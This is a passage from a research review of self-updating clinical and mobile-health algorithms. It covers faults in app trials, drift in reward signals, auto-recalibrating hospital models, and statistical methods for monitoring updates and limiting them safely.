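- In the morning, for someone who had been brushing poorly, had received more prompts and had not opened the app, its estimate of the benefit rose over the trial. The simulations produced much the same rise when prompts had no effect.

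The Oralytics algorithm used one model for all participants because each person supplied only 140 decisions. To check that choice, the researchers simulated the trial again with a separate model for each person. Average brushing scores were 69.7 with the shared model and 69.4 with separate ones. The difference is so small that a designer worried about one person's data affecting everyone else could reasonably choose separate models. The paper evaluates the algorithm's design and leaves the trial's main health analysis to other work.

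### What went wrong in the app trials

Most of the recorded faults came from the software around the learning algorithm. Seven faults affected Oralytics on 14 days between October 2023 and February 2024. The two largest were outages that affected 23 and 24 participants. Others broke the connection to a database or to data from the app. The researchers also could not use data from seven of the 79 participants because the system had saved the data incorrectly.

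The team had planned three fallback procedures before the trial. Every morning the algorithm prepared a schedule for each participant covering the next 70 days, so that during an outage the phone could follow the last schedule it had received. If the algorithm could not build a schedule, it decided at random whether to send a prompt, with a 50% chance each time. If a participant's data were missing or malformed, the system stored them but left them out of the next update.

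The first two procedures kept the service running. The third protected what the algorithm had learned, which matters more when everyone shares one model. Such a filter could stop a run of false outcomes like the 50 in the earlier example, but only if the software could detect that they were wrong.

A system can accept a plausible but incorrect entry. Oralytics scheduled its prompts an hour before the brushing times that participants reported when they joined. *SigmaScheduling* (2025), a later analysis of the trial, excluded three participants whose data were corrupted because they had entered times between midnight and 4 a.m. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) adds that reported times can also stop matching actual brushing times as the weeks pass. A badly timed prompt does little good, so the algorithm could learn that prompts don't work even though the problem is their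 timing. Neither paper measures whether this happens.

MiWaves had a more serious mix-up, which Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) report in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but did not update the algorithm's list of participants, so the algorithm gave one person the treatment meant for another. The developers fixed this within a day. Later, the computer running the trial twice ran so low on memory that parts of the system crashed. One crash interrupted a daily update, and the algorithm kept using its previous parameters until the next day's update succeeded.

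The trial teams sorted possible faults by severity. Red faults threatened participants or the scientific value of the data, yellow ones impaired learning or personalisation, and green ones only needed to be recorded for later analysis. An unreasonable number of prompts counted as red, and neither trial detected one. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Oralytics algorithm had caused no red fault by spring 2024. These checks would catch an algorithm that started sending ten prompts a day, but would miss one that stayed within its limits and gradually chose worse moments to send them.

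Poor records can make it impossible to investigate such a change afterwards. In one HeartSteps deployment, step counts sometimes arrived late, so the algorithm used estimates instead. When the true counts arrived, they overwrote the estimates, and the system kept no copy. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* that nobody could then reconstruct what the algorithm had used for some of its decisions. They recommend keeping both the estimates and the true counts. During MiWaves, developers corrected a bug that gave the algorithm the wrong time of day, and they recorded the repaired code as a new version. Without that record, an analyst could have mistaken the effect of the repair for something the algorithm had learned.

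### A reward that stops matching the goal

LowSalt4Life 2 is the clearest case of designers predicting that learning would cause drift. The app aims to reduce how much salt people eat, but it cannot detect meals as they happen. Its algorithm instead receives a reward when someone opens the app within 30 minutes of reaching a grocery store or restaurant, perhaps to look up a low-salt dish.

Gonzalez and colleagues expect this to be a reasonable substitute in the first few months, because participants are not yet used to thinking about salt. By the final month, someone who has changed their habits may choose low-salt food without opening the app. The algorithm would record this success as a failed prompt and could send fewer reminders than the designers want, even if reminders still helped to maintain the habit. Its code, reward and goal would not have changed. The designers accepted this risk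 because too many notifications are a burden and people start to ignore them.

They also chose to update rarely. They expected each person to make two to four shopping or restaurant trips a week, which would supply only about 17 to 35 decisions per person before the first update at two months. Updating monthly would have left less data for each update and required more computing.

The trial's design is unusually useful for isolating the effect of learning. For the first two months, participants in the prompting group receive a notification on 80% of their trips. The researchers then randomly assign half of them to stay on that fixed rule and half to switch to the learning algorithm. The fixed group serves the same purpose as a frozen copy, but real people act on the fixed rule's prompts. Comparing salt intake between the two groups could show whether learning helped the health goal or only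 increased use of the app.

### Hospital models that updated themselves

The COVID-19 pandemic gave Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, a strong reason to try automatic updates. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) describes models that predicted whether a patient admitted with COVID-19 would be alive after 28 days. The study used the records of 34,912 patients admitted between March 2020 and spring 2022. The models relied mainly on age and routine blood tests.

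After every 500 new patients, the system checked the model's calibration on the latest 2,000. It measured the average gap between predicted and observed survival, and updated the model only when this gap exceeded 3 percentage points.

The table compares ways of updating two of the models on 25,677 later patients. One is the group's own survival calculator, a fairly simple formula, and the other combines many decision trees.

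| Update | Calculator, AUC | Calculator, calibration error | Trees, AUC | Trees, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 | 0.119 | 0.762 | 0.109 |
| Adjust the constant | 0.753 | 0.021 | 0.759 | 0.015 |
| Adjust the constant and slope | 0.755 | 0.016 | 0.759 | 0.016 |
| Re-estimate the model | 0.749 | 0.014 | 0.749 | 0.015 |
| Re-estimate and extend it | 0.758 | 0.019 | 0.736 | 0.017 |

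Survival rose from 77% among the earlier patients to 89% among the later ones, and models that were not updated came to underestimate it. Every updating method removed more than 80% of the calibration error, which supports the case for updating. Changing only the model's constant term achieved most of this correction.

None of the updates improved the AUC, and the heaviest one reduced the tree model's from 0.762 to 0.736, probably because a refit on a few thousand recent patients gives noisier results than the original training on 7,346. Adjusting only the constant caused small losses for a different reason. It cannot reorder patients scored by the same version, but it can change how patients from different periods rank against one another once their scores are pooled. Levy and colleagues chose the lighter updates, which had fewer numbers to estimate and performed about as well.

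This is good evidence that a simple, triggered update can keep predictions accurate while outside conditions change rapidly. But the study measured the quality of predictions, not their effect on care, so it does not show what would happen if doctors acted on the scores and contaminated the outcomes used in later updates. CHARTwatch does not show this either, because although staff acted on its alerts, it did not update itself.

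### How much experience there is

The trials are small and short. If every participant completed the planned period, HeartSteps, Oralytics and MiWaves together covered about 48 person-years of learning in use. The main Omnipod 5 trial covered about 60 person-years. The Northwell study followed far more patients, but it followed them through their records.

Neither the papers on the three apps nor the FDA's account of the Omnipod 5 trial attributes any injury to what an algorithm had learned, but this is limited reassurance. Even if nobody was harmed in the app trials, their 48 person-years would be compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 6 per 100 person-years. A badly timed reminder to brush one's teeth is also far less dangerous than a wrong insulin dose or a missed case of sepsis, so a safe record with prompts is little evidence of safety in insulin dosing or sepsis detection.

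Harm caused by the pump's learning would also have been hard to recognise. Severe low blood sugar can occur with any insulin treatment, and the Omnipod 5 trial had no group using a version that had stopped adapting. Investigators could judge whether the pump had malfunctioned, but they could not compare each participant's dose with the one an unadapted version would have given.

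## How can this drift be detected?

A hospital can find out within minutes that an update has changed a system's outputs, because comparing the old and new versions requires no new patient outcomes. Finding out whether the change harms patients may take months, since accuracy checks have to wait for outcomes. The system's own alerts may also have altered those outcomes.

### Replaying cases and running a silent copy

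In a replay test, the hospital runs a fixed set of past cases through the system after every update and compares the results with those of the approved version. The inputs are identical, so a change in patients cannot explain any difference. If the outcomes in the set were recorded before the system went live, its alerts cannot have influenced them.

A replay test reveals only changes that affect the kinds of case in the test set. If an update harms 1% of patients, a random set of 300 cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For rarer conditions, the hospital has to add cases on purpose, which also lets it check for forgetting. The set should hold raw records, because a replay that starts from cleaned data would miss a fault in the software that prepares the data. The set also goes out of date, since a version can do well on patients from three years ago and badly on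 current patients.

Running a frozen copy of the model on current patients allows the comparison described earlier, which separates learning from outside change. The hospital has to store the copy's predictions where clinicians cannot see them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes this setup for a new model at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to the heart services in the first half of 2024. To run a frozen copy, a hospital would also have to keep supplying the copy's inputs after replacing a monitor or a laboratory test.

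### Counting flips

Suppose the frozen copy and the learning version each flag 200 of the same 1,000 patients. Their alert rates match, but 30 patients may have lost an alert and another 30 gained one. Comparing the two versions' results patient by patient immediately shows whom the updates have affected. The hospital should compare each new version with the approved one as well as the previous one, because 50 updates that each change the result for 1% of patients could leave up to half of all patients with a different result from the one the approved version would give.

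A flip may correct an earlier mistake, so the number of flips alone does not show harm. That number also depends on the alert threshold. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles and Denton, 2023) proposes a measure that needs no threshold. Ötles and Denton were concerned that clinicians work less well with a model whose behaviour no longer matches their expectations. Their measure takes pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without, that the old model ranked correctly, and gives the share that the new model still ranks correctly. When they trained a model that predicts hospital deaths to keep this share high, the share rose by 0.019 without a loss of overall performance.

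Siddappa and colleagues call the remaining share, the pairs that the update newly gets wrong, the flip rate. They report it beside the share of the old model's wrongly ranked pairs that the update corrects, because an update that merely copied the old model would have a flip rate of zero and correct nothing. If no scores are tied, the two shares determine the new AUC:

new AUC = old AUC × (1 − flip rate) + (1 − old AUC) × correction rate

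If the old AUC is 0.84, a flip rate of 5% and a correction rate of 26% leave it unchanged. The flip rate could be as high as 19% without changing the AUC.

### Tracking parameters and alert rates

A log of the parameters after each update can reveal a sudden fault, such as the run of 50 false outcomes that pushed the one-number system from 10% to about 46%, but it is a poor guide to smaller changes. A neural network's parameters can change a lot while it performs equally well, and a tiny change can affect many patients if their scores are near a threshold. In the invented blood-pressure table, 150 of the 1,000 patients scored exactly 30%, the alert threshold. An update that lowered their scores to 29.4% would cut alerts from 200 to 50.

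The alert rate would reveal that failure the same day. If a system normally flags 20% of patients, chance alone will rarely take the count for 1,000 patients outside the range from 162 to 238. But the alert rate stays the same when flips in opposite directions cancel out, and it also rises when patients are sicker. Comparing it with the frozen copy's alert rate on the same patients helps rule out sicker patients as the cause.

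Hospitals can also test whether their patient population has changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes two kinds of statistical test, one for shifts in patient data and one for worse performance. The first kind is not enough for a learning system, because the system can drift while the patient population stays the same, and a test of patient data would then find no change.

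### Following accuracy and calibration by group

Only outcomes can show whether a changed system is worse. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed four unchanged AI systems for 18 to 24 months. In that study, outcomes usually arrived within hours or days in acute care but took weeks in diagnostics and imaging. To shorten such delays, Feng and colleagues suggested in their 2022 paper on quality improvement that hospitals track an earlier outcome as a warning. For example, a hospital could check a model that predicts 30-day survival against survival at five days.

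Checking calibration can reveal some faults sooner than checking sensitivity, because it uses data from every patient, not just those who have the outcome. If the true rate stays at 2% but learning has halved the average prediction to 1%, a one-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting the mismatch with roughly 900 patients. But calibration can look right overall while the system overestimates risk in one group and underestimates it in another.

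Monitoring each group separately addresses this problem but needs far more data. A group that makes up a tenth of patients takes ten times as long to supply the same number of cases. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. Testing ten independent groups at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed.

### How long it takes to detect lost sensitivity

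Suppose a system caught 80% of cases at approval and now catches 70%. For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of patients with the outcome is:

n = [1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.70 × 0.30)]² ÷ (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 109

The value 1.645 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. If 2% of patients have the outcome, the hospital has to follow about 5,450 patients to find 109 cases. At the rate of the London admissions, that would take more than two and a half years.

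A system that updates after each patient would have changed thousands of times by then. The measured sensitivity would be an average over those versions, and the current version could be better or worse. Replay tests, flip counts and alert rates can keep pace with the updates, but they cannot show whether a change harms today's patients.

Comparing the learning version with a frozen copy can shorten the wait. Suppose that, on the same patients, the copy catches 80% of cases and the learning version 70%, and that the learning version catches none that the copy misses. Then 66 cases are enough to detect the drop instead of 109, though that still means about 3,300 patients.

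### Looking repeatedly without too many false alarms

A hospital will want to look at the results before the 109th case. But if it runs a separate 5% test on each week's new patients, the chance of at least one false alarm exceeds 50% after 14 weeks. Control charts, which factories have long used, avoid this problem. They plot a running statistic and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit that ordinary variation seldom reaches.

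A common type is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To watch for the fall in sensitivity, the hospital keeps a running total that starts at zero and counts only patients who have the outcome. It adds 3 points for each case the system missed and subtracts 1 for each case it caught, never going below zero. After a catch, two misses and another catch, for example, the total is 5. At 80% sensitivity, the total tends to fall by 0.2 points per case (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1), so it usually stays low. At 70%, it tends to rise by 0.2 points (0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1).

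The table shows how long this chart takes on average to reach an alarm limit of 20 points, starting from zero.

| True sensitivity | Cases until an alarm | Patients until an alarm, if 2% have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, so the alarm is false | about 555 | about 27,700 |
| 70% | about 70 | about 3,500 |

The chart detects drift faster than the fixed test partly because it allows more false alarms. Repeating the fixed test on each new block of 109 cases would produce a false alarm only about once every 2,200 cases.

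Another way to account for repeated checks is to cap the total risk of a false alarm over a period and divide that risk across the period. A hospital that accepts a 10% risk over a year could allot 2.5 percentage points to each quarter, then set its alarm limits so that random variation has at most a 2.5% chance of crossing them in any quarter.

Detection is much faster when each patient provides more information. In a blood-pressure simulation by Feng and colleagues, a CUSUM chart raised an alarm only five patients after a fairly large change. The chart used the numerical error in each patient's predicted pressure, which provides much more information per patient than a yes-or-no outcome that occurs in 2% of patients.

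These charts assume that performance was stable before the change. A system with a constant step size always wanders, so a hospital first has to measure how much the system normally wanders and decide how much is acceptable. Otherwise the chart may trigger alarms constantly, or the hospital may set the limit so high that the chart misses real harm.

### When treatment changes the outcomes

All these calculations test predictions against recorded outcomes, which is no longer a fair test once alerts lead staff to prevent some of those outcomes. In the simulation by Ansari and colleagues, the measured AUC of an unchanged hospital model fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24 as staff treated more of the flagged patients and treated them more effectively. At an AUC of 0.24, patients with the outcome usually had lower scores than patients without it, because staff had prevented the outcome in so many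 high-risk patients.

Withholding predictions from a random sample of patients would give the cleanest test but would raise the safety questions mentioned earlier. Another option is to monitor only patients who did not receive the extra treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) studied this approach in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. Untreated patients tend to have low predicted risks, so their average outcomes do not represent those of all patients. The researchers therefore compared patients with the same predicted risk. If the system gives untreated patients a 30% risk of the outcome under standard care, about 30% of them should have it.

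They proved that this comparison can detect a change in calibration if either of two assumptions holds:

- Among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. The method can also take account of other recorded factors that influence the decision.
- Doctors do use information that the system lacks, but the resulting bias stays constant. If untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% always have a true risk 5 points below that of the whole group, a later rise among the untreated still reflects a real change.

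Their simulations showed that doctors' trust in the system can delay detection. When the true risk changed most among high-risk patients and doctors treated nearly all of them, few patients remained whose outcomes could reveal the change. This delay may not occur if the risk also changes among low-risk patients.

In an earlier version of the work, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), the researchers retrained models on patients whose characteristics and risks did not change over time. They set the chart to give false alarms in 10% of runs. Retrained logistic regression stayed close to that rate, but retrained decision trees set off alarms in 19% of runs. The trees did not stay perfectly calibrated, so some of these alarms probably reflected real drift from learning.

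When the simulated patients did change, retraining delayed the alarm. After a large change, the median delay grew by 80 patients. After a small change, retraining often corrected the system before the chart raised an alarm, and fewer than half of the runs produced one. Feng and colleagues describe this as a competition between updating and monitoring. A missing alarm does no harm if retraining has already repaired the system.

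They also tried the method on records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. They began monitoring a locked version in December 2019, and the chart raised an alarm in late 2020. It raised none for a continually retrained version, whose AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. This is weak evidence for retraining, because both values are close to chance and they began monitoring that version only in October 2020, well into the pandemic. In the 2022 analysis, the researchers used 40% of new patients for retraining and kept 60% for monitoring. This separation makes the check independent but leaves fewer patients for each task.

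### Choosing what to monitor

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared six procedures for a model that predicts unplanned readmission to hospital. After seeing a patient's risk, a doctor could book a follow-up appointment within five days or discharge the patient without one. The procedures combined three criteria with two sources of data, ordinary care and randomised treatment. The criteria were:

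- the average reliability of high-risk and low-risk predictions
- the same reliability within chosen groups of patients
- whether predictions were too extreme in any chosen group, such as a predicted risk of 90% where the true risk was 70%.

The researchers simulated 12 kinds of sudden change after the 500th patient and allowed each procedure a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. Of the methods that accounted for treatment, checking for overly extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful, and it worked about equally well with ordinary and randomised data. For the other two criteria, randomisation sometimes helped, but it slowed detection when the change affected outcomes under the treatment doctors chose most often.

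A naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, partly because the measure it tracked had already dropped when the model went into use. In other settings it was among the slowest.

The check for extreme predictions is harder to interpret than an average because one small group, or poor calibration from the start, can trigger it. With ordinary data, the check also assumes that the records contain everything that influences both treatment and outcome.

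### Estimating what would have happened without the system

Charts like those of Feng and colleagues can show that performance has changed, but not by how much. Ansari and colleagues (2026) propose estimating how many outcomes the alerts prevented and adding them back.

Suppose a system flags 140 of 1,000 patients. Of these, 49 deteriorate, as do 30 of the 860 patients it does not flag. The records show that 35% of alerts were right and that sensitivity was 62% (49 of 79). Before deployment, staff gave a preventive treatment to 40 patients in every 1,000. They now give it to 110, and a separate analysis finds that it lowers the risk of deterioration by 30 percentage points. The 70 extra treatments prevented about 21 deteriorations (70 × 0.30). After adding these to the 49 among flagged patients, 50% of alerts were right (70 of 140) and sensitivity was 70% (70 of 100).

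The result depends on the estimated effect of treatment. An estimate of 20 percentage points instead of 30 would add back only 14 deteriorations, and the share of correct alerts would be 45%. The error is smaller if alerts lead to few extra treatments. For example, in a full intensive care unit, alerts may change which patients get a bed but not how many.

Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients treated by 100 simulated clinicians. When alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected estimate of sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the uncorrected estimate of the share of correct alerts was off by about 65%. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values.

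The method assumes that the system affects care only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient. It also requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and nobody can fully verify that the data are complete. The method cannot be applied unchanged to a silent frozen copy, because some patients the copy does not flag will have received an alert from the live system and been treated.

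### When good predictions accompany worse care

Even a perfect measurement of accuracy would not show whether patients are better off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's AUC can stay level or rise while its use harms patients. In one example, a hypothetical hospital wants to reduce overtreatment with palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects. It decides to treat only patients who, according to a model, will survive for six months. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get the therapy, although their tumours respond to it best.

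Numbers chosen for illustration show the effect. There are 100 patients of each type.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths but raises the AUC, because it widens the gap in survival between the two groups. If the system then retrained on these records, it would lower its survival estimate for fast-growing tumours from 50% to 30%, and the new estimate would match the records.

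The proof covers a simple case in which one yes-or-no feature divides patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Since treatment changes for only one group, a change in the AUC shows whether that group did better or worse.

| Whom the hospital now treats | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
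| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row is closest to a warning system that introduces a new treatment. There, a falling AUC means the treatment is helping. In numerical experiments with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

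They also prove, under similar assumptions, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to outcomes. If acting on its predictions had helped anyone, the observed rates would have moved away from the predicted ones. This result is compatible with monitoring untreated patients, because that method checks predictions against outcomes under standard care, while the result concerns outcomes for all patients, treated or not.

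van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to follow changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, including outcomes in important groups chosen in advance. A simple comparison before and after the system's introduction can mislead, since other policies may have changed at the same time. They regard a cluster randomised trial as the best test, in which some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to the model and others do not.

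*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review from January 2026, found only a handful of rigorous trials that randomised groups of clinicians or introduced a system in stages. A trial of a learning system would test only the versions that ran during the trial, so the hospital would have to keep monitoring treatment and outcomes afterwards.

### Who does the monitoring

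*Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies*, guidance from Britain's National Health Service reviewed in January 2023, says that internal processes can cause a model to drift even without any outside change. Developers have a legal duty to keep medical devices safe, and the organisations that adopt them have to help with monitoring and assess the effects of updates. In England and Wales, the safety standard DCB0160 legally requires this monitoring. Adopters should report concerns to the developer and to the medicines and devices regulator. The guidance warns them not to assume that the developer will bear full liability for harm, because the law on this is unsettled.

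Many hospitals do little of this work. ASTP, the US government's health technology office, reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, reports that 58.1% of hospitals in 2024 monitored AI after introducing it, most of them without continuous drift detection. Surveys may make monitoring look more thorough than it is. In the survey described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025), hospitals reported what proportion of their predictive AI had undergone such monitoring, which does not show how often anyone looked at the results.

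Hospitals check for unequal performance less often than for accuracy. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026), 61% of American hospitals that used predictive models tested the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% tested for bias. Well-resourced hospitals did so more often than rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas.

Hospitals may also need their suppliers' help to detect drift. *Are hospitals actually using AI?* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that 80% used models from the company that supplied their electronic records. These hospitals can log scores and count alerts, but they may be unable to run a frozen copy of the model or inspect its parameters unless the supplier cooperates.

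Feng and colleagues (2022) proposed that hospitals set up dedicated AI quality units of clinicians, statisticians and computing staff. They thought hospitals and suppliers would most likely share the work. A supplier can combine data from many sites but has a conflict of interest when it judges its own product, so Feng and colleagues wanted an independent body to monitor these systems nationally.

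*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) describes Assess-AI, an existing shared service run by the American College of Radiology that helps hospitals monitor how algorithms perform in use. Ten similar hospitals that pooled their cases could supply the 5,450 patients in a tenth of the time, provided they all ran the same version. If each hospital's copy learned from its own patients, the pooled result would average ten different systems and could hide a dangerous change in one of them.

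## How can updates be limited so that the system stays safe?

Monitoring finds a bad update only after it has reached patients. Makers can limit updates to stop a bad one earlier, but nearly every limit also slows the system's learning.

### Why passing every test is not enough

The simplest limit is a test that each new version must pass before release. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines what happens when software applies such a test automatically and repeatedly. Under its rule, a new version is acceptable if it beats a reference version on at least one measure and is no worse on any other by more than a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Without this margin, few updates would pass, because a gain in sensitivity often slightly lowers specificity, which means more false alarms.

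Suppose the margin is 0.02 and each update is compared with the version then in use. Each update lowers one measure by 0.02 and raises the other by 0.001, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| After 1 update | 0.780 | 0.801 |
| After 2 updates | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| After 10 updates | 0.705 | 0.705 |

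If the maker has enough data to measure such small differences, all ten updates pass, yet together they lower each measure by 0.095. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the outcome, the tenth version misses about 10 more cases than the original and raises about 86 more false alarms. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a series of new drugs can each be slightly worse than the one before. Testing each update against the original would have rejected the second update, which is worse than the original on both measures.

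If updates are tested only against the original system, an update could undo most of a large improvement made since approval and still pass.

Feng and colleagues therefore designed two policies that control how errors build up. Both require a new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, and an approval that fails this requirement counts as bad. One policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 time points to at most 0.2. Each test uses part of the allowed risk of a wrong approval, and the maker gets that part back when the test drops out of the window.

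The other policy limits the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements, so a maker earns more budget by showing that a version is better, with no loss tolerated. If the ratio counted all approvals instead, a maker could easily inflate the count by switching back and forth between two versions that were acceptable replacements for each other.

The table shows each policy's sensitivity in three of the simulations, which used a margin of 0.05. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

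| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse (final) | Proposals improve, then fall and rise (final) | Proposals retrained on growing data (average over the run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Test against the original | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Test against the current version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
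| Limit the ratio of bad approvals | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

Testing against the current version failed to prevent bio-creep in the first simulation, and testing against the original missed much of the improvement in the second. The two error-controlling policies came close to the best result in both. As the last column shows, though, when retraining produced good updates, these policies adopted them later than a policy of approving everything. Every policy that updated at all still reached a sensitivity of about 0.95 by the end.

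### When the patients change too

These results come from simulations in which the patient population stayed constant, except for one set designed to break that assumption. The policies also need correct outcomes from a representative sample of current patients. Feng and colleagues warn that the true outcome may be impossible to observe for a cancer blood test they discuss, because the test result will affect what patients and doctors do.

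The error-controlling policies still work fairly well when the population changes, as long as better versions stay better, but they can approve worse versions when the ranking keeps changing. In one simulation, each proposed version was worse than the current one on average but looked better at certain times. The policy that limited the number of bad approvals adopted some of these versions and ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, while the original would have had 0.773.

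*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) extends the work to populations that change by a limited amount at each step. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from very cautious to very permissive, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It can also abstain, in which case the software gives no prediction and the clinician decides. Each abstention counts as a fixed loss. If the changes stay within the assumed limit, the expected average loss never exceeds this fixed loss plus a chosen margin.

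With 12 candidate strategies, the method matched or beat the best of the fixed strategies in all four simulated settings. Feng also tried it on the Boston intensive-care records, using a model that predicted death in hospital and was retrained every quarter. The locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. The new method kept the average loss at around 0.08, and approving every update did slightly better, at 0.075. Caution brought no visible benefit on those data, though a maker could not have known in advance that every update would be harmless. The guarantee also depends on how much harm abstention really does. For example, a silent sepsis alarm may be much more dangerous at night than when a senior doctor is on the ward.

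Experience with real devices is little help in choosing a policy because makers have reported retraining so few models. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), an analysis of updates to authorised AI devices, estimated the share at 1.4% within two years.

### Updates that only look better

A maker usually tries several candidate updates and proposes the one that scores best. Suppose 20 candidates are all as good as the current model, and chance gives each measured gain a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. On average, the top scorer will appear about 1.9 points better than the current model. If the maker tests the update on the same data used to choose it, an update that achieves nothing will nearly always look like an improvement.

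Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found that in 12 clinical prediction tasks based on stored data, 20% of the updates with a higher validation score brought no improvement on separate data. The proposed remedy is to split the labelled cases into three parts, choose a candidate update using two of them, test it on the third, and then rotate the parts. An update is accepted only if a cautious estimate of its gain exceeds a minimum. None of the accepted updates failed on the separate data.

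The clinical result needs some caution because an earlier run failed a check on whether one data source was driving the result, and Sunaryono then doubled the number of trials per task. Across all five datasets, most of them larger than the clinical one, 38% to 64% of accepted updates with an apparent gain of half a percentage point or less were no real improvement. For apparent gains of more than 2 points, the share was at most 4%. This pattern matters more than the clinical result for systems that learn continually, because weekly updates to a mature model will mostly offer small gains.

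Frequent updating also gives bad versions more chances to pass. If every weekly update in a year is bad and each has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) addresses this by spreading one error allowance over an unlimited number of updates. Update number r gets a share of 6/(π²r²), and these shares add up to 1. With a total allowance of 5%, the first update gets about 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the fifty-second 0.001%.

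Sun and colleagues applied this to AI agents that analyse data. One agent judged whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body as a reference product does. It was meant to approve non-equivalent products no more than 5% of the time. This error rate reached 9.8% without the checks and stayed at or below 4.5% with them. With the checks, the agent's power to recognise equivalent products was 82% of what the best valid updates would have given it.

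Researchers can simulate as much fresh test data as they need, but a hospital has to wait for patients. By the standard formula for sample size, the fifty-second weekly test would need about four times as many patients as a single test at the 5% level. Reusing an old test set would avoid the wait but make the test less trustworthy. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme example in which an updated version gives the right answer on every stored case and the wrong one on everything else. A hospital that replays past cases after every update therefore needs to keep some of them away from whoever develops the updates.

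Comparing versions patient by patient can reduce the number of outcomes needed. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that two versions that give a patient the same answer are either both right or both wrong. If they disagree on 1% of patients, the maker knows without checking any outcomes that their accuracy differs by at most 1 percentage point. When versions disagree more often, the maker needs to check outcomes only for a sample of the disagreements. In experiments outside medicine, 56% of harmless updates passed without any outcomes. Updates that did need checking required a median of 327 outcomes, compared with 2,906 when the sample came from all cases.

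For a rare outcome, however, a small drop in accuracy can hide a large drop in sensitivity. Among 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the outcome, a 1% disagreement rate means the two versions differ on 10 patients. If all 10 have the outcome and only the old version caught them, accuracy falls by 1 percentage point and sensitivity by 50. To detect this, the maker would have to apply the method separately to patients with the outcome, and would again need outcome data to identify them.

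Contaminated outcomes can also make the worse version look better. Suppose the live version flags ten patients whom the new version would not flag. All ten would deteriorate without help, but staff rescue six. The records then show six false alarms and four correct ones, so the new version appears more accurate on these patients, even though it would have missed all ten.

### A small adjustable layer over a fixed model

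Instead of testing each update, a maker can choose an updating method that comes with a guarantee. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, leave the original model alone and let only a small layer on top of it learn:

revised risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × original score + c × refitted score)))

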